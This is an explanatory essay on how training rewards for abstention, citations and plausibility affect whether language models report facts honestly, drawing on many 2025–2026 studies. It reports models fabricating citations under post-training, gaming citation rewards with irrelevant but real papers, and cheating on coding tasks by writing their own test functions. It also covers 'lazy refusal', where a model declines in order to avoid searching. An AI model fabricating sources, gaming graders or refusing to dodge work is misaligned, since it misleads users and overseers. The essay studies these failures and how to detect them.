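Some users may also lose more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models tend to know less about minority cultures and about topics in languages with little online text. Rewarding a model for answering only what it knows would teach it to refuse more questions on these subjects. Refusing is safer than inventing answers, but people who ask about these subjects would find the product less useful.

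Users may not want a model to say "I don't know." In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters penalized refusals more than factual errors. A company that trains on such ratings, or that loses customers to a rival whose model answers more often, has a reason to accept more guessing than its users would choose if they could see which answers were false.

### Who should choose the penalty?

The right penalty for an error depends on the harm it does, which can vary even for the same question. A wrong e-book total matters little in a pub quiz but could matter a lot in a budget hearing. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect such harms, but consider it impractical because it depends on the question, the product and the user. They argue that a stated threshold makes a test fair even if the number is arbitrary, and that one model can then be the best at every threshold. Without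 a stated threshold, a model that often says "I don't know" will score higher under some penalties, and a model that usually guesses will score higher under others.

This answers the objection for tests better than for products. Few people will open a conversation by stating a threshold, so a developer has to choose a default. If the model is trained to estimate its own confidence, the developer can at least set different defaults for a medical service and a trivia game.

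### Answers that commit to nothing

Three-way scoring also has no category for many useful answers. If the true total is 26,500, "probably between 20,000 and 30,000" gives a reader much more information than "I don't know", but SimpleQA would grade both as not attempted. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that a model can also express doubt by hedging, omitting details or asking a question.

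Giving credit for vaguer answers creates a new way to cheat. A model that earned full marks for any true range would learn to give very wide ones, such as "between zero and a million." A grader could take off points for width, but it would need a rule for every kind of answer, and many vague answers aren't numbers. Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by a program, partly because a language-model judge that sometimes gives credit for hedged text weakens the incentive to report confidence honestly.

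### Holding a story

An editor who doubts the council member's 41,000 figure faces a similar choice and can hold the story until the e-book supplier's invoices arrive. By then, the budget vote may have taken place or a rival paper may have published first. But if the editor prints a wrong figure, the paper will have to run a correction and will lose some of its reputation. The editor will want more certainty before printing that the librarian invented the total than before printing the total itself, and so sets a different threshold for each claim.

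Holding a story also gives the reporter time to find out more, whereas "I don't know" often ends the inquiry. The closest equivalent for a model is to keep searching before it gives up. Zhang and colleagues found that rewards for abstaining can discourage this, because refusing takes less work than searching several times. They call this "lazy refusal", and their courage factor is meant to counter it. An editor would have the same problem if a reporter earned as much for dropping a story as for making the phone calls.

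Readers seldom learn that a newspaper has held back a story, so they don't blame it for the omission. A chatbot's user sees the refusal to answer their question, which may be one reason people rate refusals lower. A bare "I don't know" also tells the user less than a label such as "Unproven", which at least means that somebody looked at the evidence. If asked for a library's 2019 figure, for example, a model could more usefully say that it doesn't know, but that the library's annual report or the supplier's invoices should have it.

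## Do citation requirements make claims checkable?

A developer can require a model to cite a source when it states a figure, so that readers can compare the claim with evidence from outside the model. But a model can make up a convincing citation as easily as a convincing number, and the comparison only works if the source exists and supports the claim.

### Four tests for a citation

Suppose a model writes that the town library lent 41,000 e-books in 2019 and cites a source, but the library's lending log shows 26,500. The table shows how much different citations would help a reader catch the error.

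| What the model cites | Exists? | On topic? | Supports the claim? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small-Town E-Lending in 2019", a study nobody wrote | No | | | |
| The library's 2019 report on repairing its roof | Yes | No | | |
| A council page saying that the library lent "up to 41,000 e-books and audiobooks" | Yes | Yes | No | |
| The annual report, which gives 41,000 because of a clerk's error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
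| The lending log, cited for 26,500 instead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each test takes more work than the one before it. A program can look up whether a document exists and compare its words with the claim to guess whether the topic matches. Someone has to read the passage closely to judge whether it supports the claim, and they need other evidence to judge whether the source is reliable, as when an editor asks how the council member knows. A reward that covers only existence and topic doesn't train a model to cite reliable sources that support its claims.

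### Inventing sources on request

Asking for sources can make answers worse if the model has nowhere to look them up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had an obscure one, and a third had none, so any citation a model gave for the last group was invented.

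Base models fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 56.7% for post-trained models. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but reduced it in the three original base models. The two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 after Naboulsi added three more models, including a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length can't explain the result.

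Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A grader that counts sources without checking them would favor answers with invented ones. But this doesn't prove that such a grader caused the fabrication. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The models may have invented sources because they were instructed to cite something. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results.

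*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested how well models recall legal sources without a search tool. Its questions, built from 1,000 US court opinions, asked 21 models to list the cases each court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. In 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific case instead of abstaining.

These scores overstate the fabrication, because a real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Telling them to admit uncertainty reduced confident inventions but did not produce more correct citations. They did better at judging a case that somebody else had cited, but those scores seem to depend on something other than knowledge of the law, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 90.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.4.

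### Rewarding existence alone

A 2026 student project at Stanford gives a small illustration of what happens when a reward covers only the existence test. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases, and the reward was

(real references − 2 × invented references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

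An answer with no references earned −1. On 40 new questions, with four answers to each, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of real references rose from 168 to 287. The model gave fewer digital identifiers, which are easy to get wrong, and mentioned the *New England Journal of Medicine* more often. On one niche question, it shifted to citing famous papers about other subjects, which the reward counted as a success because the papers existed.

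The formula also had a weakness that the model didn't exploit. If a share *v* of the references is real, the main term equals *v* − 2(1 − *v*), or 3*v* − 2. This exceeds −1, the score for citing nothing, only when *v* is greater than one-third, and the trained model reached only 23%. It would have scored higher without references, but it kept giving seven or eight per answer. Perhaps it left them out too rarely for training to reinforce doing so.

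### From quoted evidence to citation rewards

The idea of rewarding a model for showing its evidence goes back to two systems that could search. One was OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which used a text-only web browser and collected quotations as it read. Raters compared pairs of answers along with their quotations, and a reward model learned their preferences. The quotations let raters judge whether an answer was supported without researching the question themselves.

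DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Software limited the text inside the quotation marks to words from the page, so the system could not invent quotations. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions, and for 90% of the rest when it declined to answer the third it was least sure about. DeepMind warned that a claim with a supporting quotation can still be false, because the page may be wrong.

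*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests models that must quote clinical guidelines verbatim. The judge is instructed to treat the quotation as the only evidence and, when two verdicts seem to fit equally well, to choose the one that gives less credit.

Language models have largely taken over the raters' work. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini choose the better of two answers and trained a reward model on about 35,000 of its choices. One of the four criteria was whether the answer referred to its sources, but o3-mini was told to give more weight to completeness and the absence of made-up content. On 300 pairs, people agreed with o3-mini 81% of the time. More recent rewards check individual claims against the pages a model cites.

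### CaRR: correct answers with connected evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, January 2026) presents one such reward, CaRR, for agents that search the web over many steps to answer a difficult question. If developers reward only the final answer, an agent can guess it from one or two clues and ignore the rest.

Suppose the question is "Which town has a library that a mill owner founded, whose daughter was a painter, and which lent more e-books than printed books in 2019?" The scoring goes as follows:

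1. Before training, a language model splits the question into short statements with blanks for the unknown names, such as "[mill owner] founded the library in [town]."
2. A judge checks whether the agent's final answer fills in each name.
3. A program collects what the agent read on the pages it cites, up to 20 of them. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each completed statement.
4. The program keeps a supported statement only if it connects to the final answer through other supported statements. A well-sourced fact about an unrelated mill owner earns nothing.

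The evidence score is the share of all the statements that the program keeps. The reward for one attempt is then

0.7 × *C* + 0.3 × *C* × (evidence score ÷ best evidence score among the attempts)

where *C* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. An agent that names the right town with no usable citations earns 0.7. If it supports three of four statements and another attempt supports all four, it earns 0.925. An agent that names the wrong town earns nothing, however good its citations are.

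The evidence term matters more than its weight of 0.3 suggests. When every attempt in a group finds the right town, their rewards differ only because of their citations, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference.

These results are for a model with 30 billion parameters. BrowseComp is a test of facts that are hard to find online. The last three columns cover a set of its questions that all three versions answered correctly, with an average of 10.1 statements per question.

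| Training | BrowseComp accuracy | Pages cited | Statements supported | Supported and connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 18.9% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| CaRR | 24.8% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Training that rewarded only correct answers left the agent with less evidence than it had before training. CaRR reversed this decline and improved accuracy over the answer-only reward by an average of 6.0 points across four tests, and by 8.0 points for a smaller model. Still, the CaRR-trained agent fully documented only about half of the statements behind its correct answers. Zhang and colleagues counted these statements with the same method they used to reward the agent, so errors in the method could affect both the training and the count. People who checked 164 of the judge's decisions about whether statements were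 supported agreed with 95.1% of them.

The researchers also tried rewarding evidence when the final answer was wrong. The smaller model's BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below its level before reinforcement learning. Removing the connection check reduced accuracy from 17.5% to 15.1%, because the agent learned to collect facts unrelated to its answer.

CaRR checks whether a cited page exists, is on topic and supports the claim. It doesn't check whether the page is reliable, so it needs a known correct answer to penalize an agent that relies on a bad source. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with one.

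### DeepRubric: a zero for missing sources

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, published in June 2026, Zhu, Wei and colleagues describe a reward for longer research reports. Half of the reward depends on a checklist they build from documents before training, 20% on citations, and the remaining 30% on format and on searching enough.

The citation measure splits the report into claims, and a language model judges each one. Recall here means the claim has the support it needs, and precision means its source is relevant.

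| Claim | Recall | Precision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, and the source fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, and the source partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, but the source is unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not cited, but needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not cited, and doesn't need a source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of these scores makes up 60% of the citation measure. The other 40% mostly depends on whether the model retrieved the passages it cites, with small bonuses for spreading the citations out and using up to six different sources.

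Suppose a short report has three claims that score 1, 1 and 0.67, and the model adds "The library lent 26,500 e-books in 2019" without a source. The average falls from 0.89 to 0.67, which reduces the total reward by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.22, or about 0.03. The checklists have seven items on average, so if the items count equally, a correct statement that satisfies one of them adds up to 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.07. An unsourced figure therefore raises the total reward if it is true and the checklist asks for it, and lowers the reward otherwise.

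Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions about scientific literature.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After 200 worked examples | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 72.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples, before the model received any reward. Reinforcement learning added another 7.6 points of precision and 10.8 of recall, but Zhu and colleagues did not test the citation reward separately from the rest.

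The checklists were tested on 750 reports, each paired with a copy in which three to five facts had been changed. A judge scored both versions. It failed to prefer the original in 6.1% of cases when the checklist was built from documents, and in 13.2% when the checklist was written after a search based on the question alone.

### How well do automatic citation checkers work?

These rewards are only as reliable as the programs that check the citations. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that many programs for checking whether a reference exists raise too many false alarms. They collected 2,526 references to computer science papers, some real and some with errors such as an invented title, swapped authors or the wrong conference. The last column below is calculated for a set in which 2% of the references are faulty, a rate they consider realistic for conference papers.

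| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Matching program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

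Out of 1,000 references, 20 would be faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of them but would also flag about 158 real ones. An editor could check the flagged references by hand. If the same checker were used to set training rewards, it would often penalize a model for citing a real paper.

Searching the databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more faults, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though no database lists every paper. The two-stage checker in the last row avoided this by sending only the uncertain cases to the language model. Kim and colleagues built its first stage alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit. Checkers are also more likely to wrongly flag papers newer than their training text. GPT-5.1 did so for 75.9% of the real papers in a more recent set.

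Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking that the source exists. Lawyers have been in trouble over invented cases since 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two of them for a brief with citations from ChatGPT. A database search can catch most such inventions. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, studied a subtler error by changing only the page number in real legal citations. When models missed the change, they accepted the citation because the case was about the right subject. Models told to check the cited page caught more errors but also rejected more good citations.

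In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 198 passages, each with a careful claim and one that went slightly further than the passage. For example, one passage put Ebola's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, at around 1.5 to 2.0, and the exaggerated claim put it at exactly 2.0. The researchers asked four language models how well the passage supported each claim.

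The judges failed to score the careful claim higher in 47.2% of the comparisons. When the prompt told them to consider how strong a claim the passage justified, the figure fell to 24.5%. A simple count of shared words failed in 32.8%, which was better than the judges did with the ordinary prompt. This is partly because ties counted as failures. The judges had only three possible scores and could easily give both claims full marks, while word counts seldom tie. The researchers chose passages where exaggeration was easy, so these rates don't show how often it happens in practice.

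For the reliability test, a judge needs information beyond the cited page. In a pilot for their study of replaced internet standards, Shah and colleagues measured how many outdated citations a judge caught, minus its false alarms on the same citations at a date when they were still valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46 points with the citation alone and 92 with both the old and the new document. The judges seemed to rely partly on resemblance. In the main study, whenever they saw both texts and wrongly called a document replaced, the two had nearly identical titles. A judge might therefore notice the problem if shown both the library's annual report and its corrected version, but would have little evidence of it from the original alone.

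### What newsrooms found when they checked

Two large studies by journalists tested citations in products people use. In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's title, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results.

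The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. Of Grok 3's 200 links, 154 led to error pages. Most people don't use these tools to find the source of an excerpt, but the task is a useful test because it has a definite right answer.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, examined more ordinary use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and rated more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had significant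 problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

Sourcing problems were more common than inaccuracies. An assistant can give the right answer but cite a source that doesn't contain it, so a reader who follows the link can't confirm the answer. In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Both studies tested systems that newer ones have since replaced.

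### Citations that raise trust without raising accuracy

Readers may trust a citation without opening it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with and without citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

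Ratings of usefulness may not favor good citations. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined four early AI search engines. The cited pages fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences, and the engines whose answers seemed more useful to people tended to have less accurate citations. A company that trained a model on such ratings could end up rewarding answers that only appear to be supported by evidence.

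A citation requirement can do harm if nobody checks the citations. A link to a real but irrelevant council page makes a false figure, such as "41,000", look as though someone has verified it. Without the link, readers could at least see that the figure had no source.

### True claims with nothing to cite

Strict checking also penalizes true claims whose evidence isn't online, such as the total in a library's lending log. If a model gets the total from a document a user uploaded, the claim has good evidence, but a grader that searches the web won't find it.

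Other claims follow from sources without appearing in any of them. Suppose the supplier's four quarterly invoices add up to 26,500 loans, a number that appears on none of them. DeepRubric's instructions describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to part of the source, so a judge that followed them closely might give a correct sum only half credit or none. Training on such scores would encourage a model to copy sentences from its sources instead of combining information from them.

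A citation requirement can also favor a published error, such as the council member's 41,000, over a true figure from an offline log. Developers could reduce this by accepting a description of an offline record, such as "the library's lending log for 2019", if the answer also says that nobody has checked the record. The reader could then phone the library, but an automatic grader still couldn't tell whether the log exists.

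## When is plausibility good enough?

A grader that requires a source for every sentence will be slow and expensive, and will reject some true claims. People accept most of what they read and hear without asking for a source, because it sounds right and they have no reason to doubt it, and this usually works.

### Plausibility as evidence

Claims that look likely to a well-informed judge are true more often than claims that don't. Suppose nine in ten town libraries lend e-books. Someone who knows this can accept "The town library lends e-books" without checking and will be wrong about one time in ten. The same knowledge doesn't help much with "The town library lent 41,000 e-books in 2019", because dozens of other totals sound just as likely.

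But a librarian who gives that total has probably looked it up, so it matters who is speaking as well as how the sentence sounds.

Checking is also expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have people check one short biography, and at that price, checking a million training answers would cost $4 million. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a cheaper method for research reports. A small model approves a claim if it is more than 99% confident that one of the most relevant passages supports it, and a more expensive model judges the rest. *OpenFC* (2026) trains a fact-checking model with a reward that shrinks when it makes redundant searches, which encourages it to stop once it has enough evidence.

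Some good claims have no source to cite, such as a sum that nobody has published. Others rest on what the writer saw. A reporter who finds a library locked at noon is the source for that fact, and the AP's attribution rule exempts what its journalists have witnessed. A language model can calculate the sum, but it has no firsthand observation like the reporter's to report.

### What Wikipedia leaves uncited

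Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article, but the 2024 version requires editors to cite that source only for quotations, material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious material about people who are living or recently dead. The burden of proof is on the editor who adds the claim. Wikipedia's explanatory essay *Likely to be challenged* defines "likely" as more than a 50% chance that somebody will object in good faith.

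People mostly challenge claims that sound doubtful, so plausibility affects which sentences need a citation. Requiring sources for obvious claims as well can become absurd. The Signpost's *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022), a reprint of an essay by Wikipedia editors, mentions an editor who demanded a source for the claim that most people have five digits on each hand. It also criticizes some editors for adding dozens of "citation needed" tags to an article, which makes it almost unreadable.

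Universities make a similar exception for common knowledge. Harvard University's *The Exception* tells students they needn't cite a source for the molecular structure of water but should cite one whenever they are unsure. But common knowledge can be wrong. Chapman Learning Commons' *How to Cite Common Knowledge* gives the example of the popular belief that the sky is blue because it reflects the ocean. A grader that relied on general opinion would reward that explanation.

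Wikipedia's rule also needs people with time to make challenges and answer them. *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 350,000 articles had at least one "citation needed" tag in February 2019. Text from language models added to the work, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports of problems with it. In March 2026, editors voted to prohibit such text in articles, though they can still use a model to polish their own writing if it adds no content (Bill Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). A rule that leaves plausible claims alone until somebody objects works only if false claims arrive slowly enough for people to catch them.

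### May a hearer believe without checking?

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything people learn from someone's say-so. David Hume called this kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than any other (quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony*, 2018). Most philosophers agree that testimony can give people knowledge, but they disagree about what a hearer needs before believing it.

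The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main positions. Reductionists say a hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker is reliable. Non-reductionists say a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a defeater, a reason to think the claim is false or unlikely to be true.

A traveler who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. This favors the non-reductionists, as does the fact that young children learn from their parents long before they could have evidence that their parents are reliable. Also, no one has time to check enough history and medicine personally to show that testimony is generally reliable, and using other people's testimony to show it would be circular.

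Reductionists reply that a right to believe by default makes people gullible. In one of their examples, aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be irrational. Some philosophers therefore combine the two views. They require that the speaker be reliable and that the hearer have at least enough reason to make trust not irrational.

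If a hearer knows that a model was rewarded in training for sounding right, that knowledge works much like a defeater. It weakens the inference from "this sounds right" to "this is right", though it doesn't show that a given claim is false. On the combined view, if a reliable model and an unreliable one gave the same answer in the same words, the hearer would be justified in believing only the reliable one.

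### How much is a judge's approval worth?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much training weakens that inference. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. When a judge accepts the claim,

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of true claims accepted ÷ share of false claims accepted)

The table applies the rule to Zhou's experiment, which trained a small model on its own verdicts. It shows the chance that an accepted answer is right when the prior chance is 50% and when it is 20%, which is close to the model's actual accuracy. The last row gives the results when the same judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer.

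| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Chance of being right, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.4% | 65.1% | 1.48 | 60% | 27% |
| After training | 96.5% | 90.6% | 1.07 | 52% | 21% |
| Solves the problem itself | 97% | 1.2% | 81 | 99% | 95% |

Before training, the judge's approval was weak evidence that an answer was right, and afterward it was almost no evidence at all. The judge treated right answers the same way as before, but wrong answers had come to look like right ones. Plausibility loses its value as evidence when a speaker has practiced sounding plausible. A listener has more reason to trust a figure that a council member happens to remember than one that a consultant picked from ten because a test audience found it the most believable.

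Rejection was more informative than acceptance, so judging plausibility is more useful for throwing out bad claims than for confirming good ones. For a claim with even odds of being right, a rejection before training lowered the chance to 9%. After training, a rejection lowered it only to 27%, which was still a much bigger change than acceptance made.

These rates come from one model and one set of mathematics problems, so other judges will have different rates. A developer can't learn a judge's rates from its verdicts alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the full training record, including every answer, every verdict and the model's own probabilities, can be identical whether the accepted answers are all correct or some are wrong. Somebody has to check at least some of the answers against other evidence.

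### The arithmetic of spot checks

A simple illustration shows how far a few checks might go. Suppose a false claim earns 1 if nobody checks it and loses *F* if somebody does. Checkers pick a share *q* of claims at random, and "I don't know" earns 0. A fabricated claim then earns, on average,

(1 − *q*) − *q* × *F*

This is below zero when *F* is greater than (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

| Share of claims checked | Penalty needed to stop fabrication from paying |
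|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | more than 1 |
| 1 in 3 | more than 2 |
| 1 in 4 | more than 3 |
| 1 in 10 | more than 9 |
| 1 in 100 | more than 99 |

If a checker examines one claim in ten, a penalty just above 9 deters only claims that are almost certain to be false. Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true and probability *q* of being checked, and it earns 1 unless the checker finds it false, in which case it loses *F*. Its average reward is then 1 − *q* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *F*). With *q* = 0.1 and *F* = 9, this equals *p*, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right still earns 0.2 on average. For the average reward to be positive only when the model is more than 75% sure, the penalty has to be 39. If the checker examined every claim, a penalty of 3 would be enough.

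Large penalties also magnify the checker's mistakes. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a share *e* of the true claims it examines. With a penalty of 39 and one claim in ten checked, a true claim earns 1 − 4*e* on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 16% of real references in the test by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, and at that rate a true claim would earn only 0.36. If the checker wrongly rejected more than 25% of the true claims it examined, true claims would lose reward on average.

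The illustration assumes that the model responds to its average reward, can't predict which claims will be checked, and receives the full penalty. The second assumption fails if checkers can examine only topics with good online records. For a small library's lending total, *q* would then be zero, and no penalty would be large enough.

### Partial checks in training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested partial checking on programming problems. Their model could cheat by writing its own test function, which the ordinary grader then ran. They started from a version that cheated in 24% of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps, using a stricter test to recheck some of the answers that had passed. In every row of the table except the last, the penalty for a caught cheat was as large as the reward for an uncaught one.

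| Passing answers checked | How the researchers chose them | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% |
| A third | Single answers at random | 46% to 56% |
| A third | Problems with the fewest passing answers first | Near zero |
| A fifth | Problems with the fewest passing answers first | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| A tenth | Problems with the fewest passing answers first | 40% to 45% |
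| A tenth | Problems at random, with the effect of each check multiplied by ten | 0.8% |

The simple formula correctly predicts that randomly checking a third of the answers would fail, because the penalty only equaled the gain and needed to be more than twice as large. Choosing which answers to check made up for the small penalty. Training compared the model's 16 attempts at each problem with one another. A cheat got a boost of 3.75 if it was the only passing attempt, but only 0.56 if it was one of 12, so checking problems with few passing answers removed much more of the reward for cheating.

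This training method can also weaken the effect of a large penalty. Because it divides by the standard deviation, a caught answer's score can't fall below −3.75 in a group of 16. As the penalty grows, every other answer's score approaches +0.25, even if that answer is an uncaught cheat. In a second task, with arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues checked 28% of passing answers at random and scaled up the penalty to match. The final cheating rate was 19% with the division and below 1% without it. But the models trained without the division scored 6 to 12 points lower on new problems than models trained with targeted checks.

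Moya and colleagues had a more encouraging result on a toy task in which a small model replaced digits according to rules. The ordinary grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right. Without further checks, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were right. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were right, compared with 97.2% when they checked all of them.

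Neither study used factual claims, and both had a reliable answer for every check. A person phoning libraries would be slower and would sometimes get no answer.

### Which claims to check first

Random checks discourage fabrication across all claims, but a developer or editor with little time will also want to check the claims most likely to do damage, which are those that are specific, consequential, surprising or hard for the reader to test.

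| Claim | What stands out | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Libraries lend books." | Nothing | Accept it |
| "The town library lends e-books." | A reader can easily find out | Accept it in casual use |
| "The town library lent 41,000 e-books in 2019." | Specific and hard for a reader to test | Check it before a budget hearing |
| "The town library lent more e-books than any other in the country." | Specific and surprising | Check it, preferably with two independent sources |
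| "The head librarian invented the total." | Could ruin a person's career | Check it or leave it out |

Wikipedia's editors make similar distinctions. Redi and colleagues compiled the editors' reasons for requiring a citation, such as that a sentence contains statistics or a quotation, describes someone's private life, or makes a surprising claim. They also trained a program to predict which sentences need a citation. Its F1 score was 0.9 out of 1, so software could do some of this sorting. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, exceptional claims need several high-quality sources. These include claims that contradict the prevailing view among experts and claims supported only by people with a conflict of interest.

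A checker can also focus on speakers with no track record. Wiki Education, which helps newcomers write for Wikipedia, spot-checked their work mainly to make sure the citations were real, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

Surprise alone is a poor guide to which claims to check, because a model trained to sound plausible will make few surprising errors. The invented lending total is as unsurprising as a real one would be. Some checks should be random, or the model will learn that unsurprising claims go unchecked.

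### What a strict source rule loses

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, argued in 2006 that editors should aggressively remove unsourced claims. He titled his message "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". But when many of the claims are true, removing them also loses useful information. Suppose a model makes 100 claims that nobody can find a source for, and 80 of them are right. Deleting them all prevents 20 errors but loses 80 facts, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than four times as much harm as a fact does good. Errors could easily be that harmful in claims about drug doses, but probably not in claims about local history.

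A strict rule also favors what is already published. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, an editor who is sure that something is true still can't add it until a reliable source has published it. An editor could add a wrong figure from the library's annual report, because organizations' own publications are usually acceptable sources for facts about themselves, but couldn't add the right figure from an internal log. Critics have long accused Wikipedia of gender and racial bias, and a rule that relies on published sources will reproduce any gaps in what people publish.

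In training, accepting false claims may be more dangerous than rejecting true ones, because a model can learn to exploit the error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines a grader as optimistic where it scores answers above their true value and pessimistic where it scores them below. Before training, the researchers measured these errors by giving each grader texts with known citations, some faithful and others padded or irrelevant. The optimistic graders were the ones that models exploited. This favors strict graders, but a pessimistic grader can still teach a model to leave out true claims.

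A developer could reduce that loss by deducting points only for claims that a source contradicts and giving unsupported claims zero, the same as "I don't know". A person could then check a random sample of the unsupported claims by phoning the library, and the model would earn credit for 26,500 if the log confirmed it.
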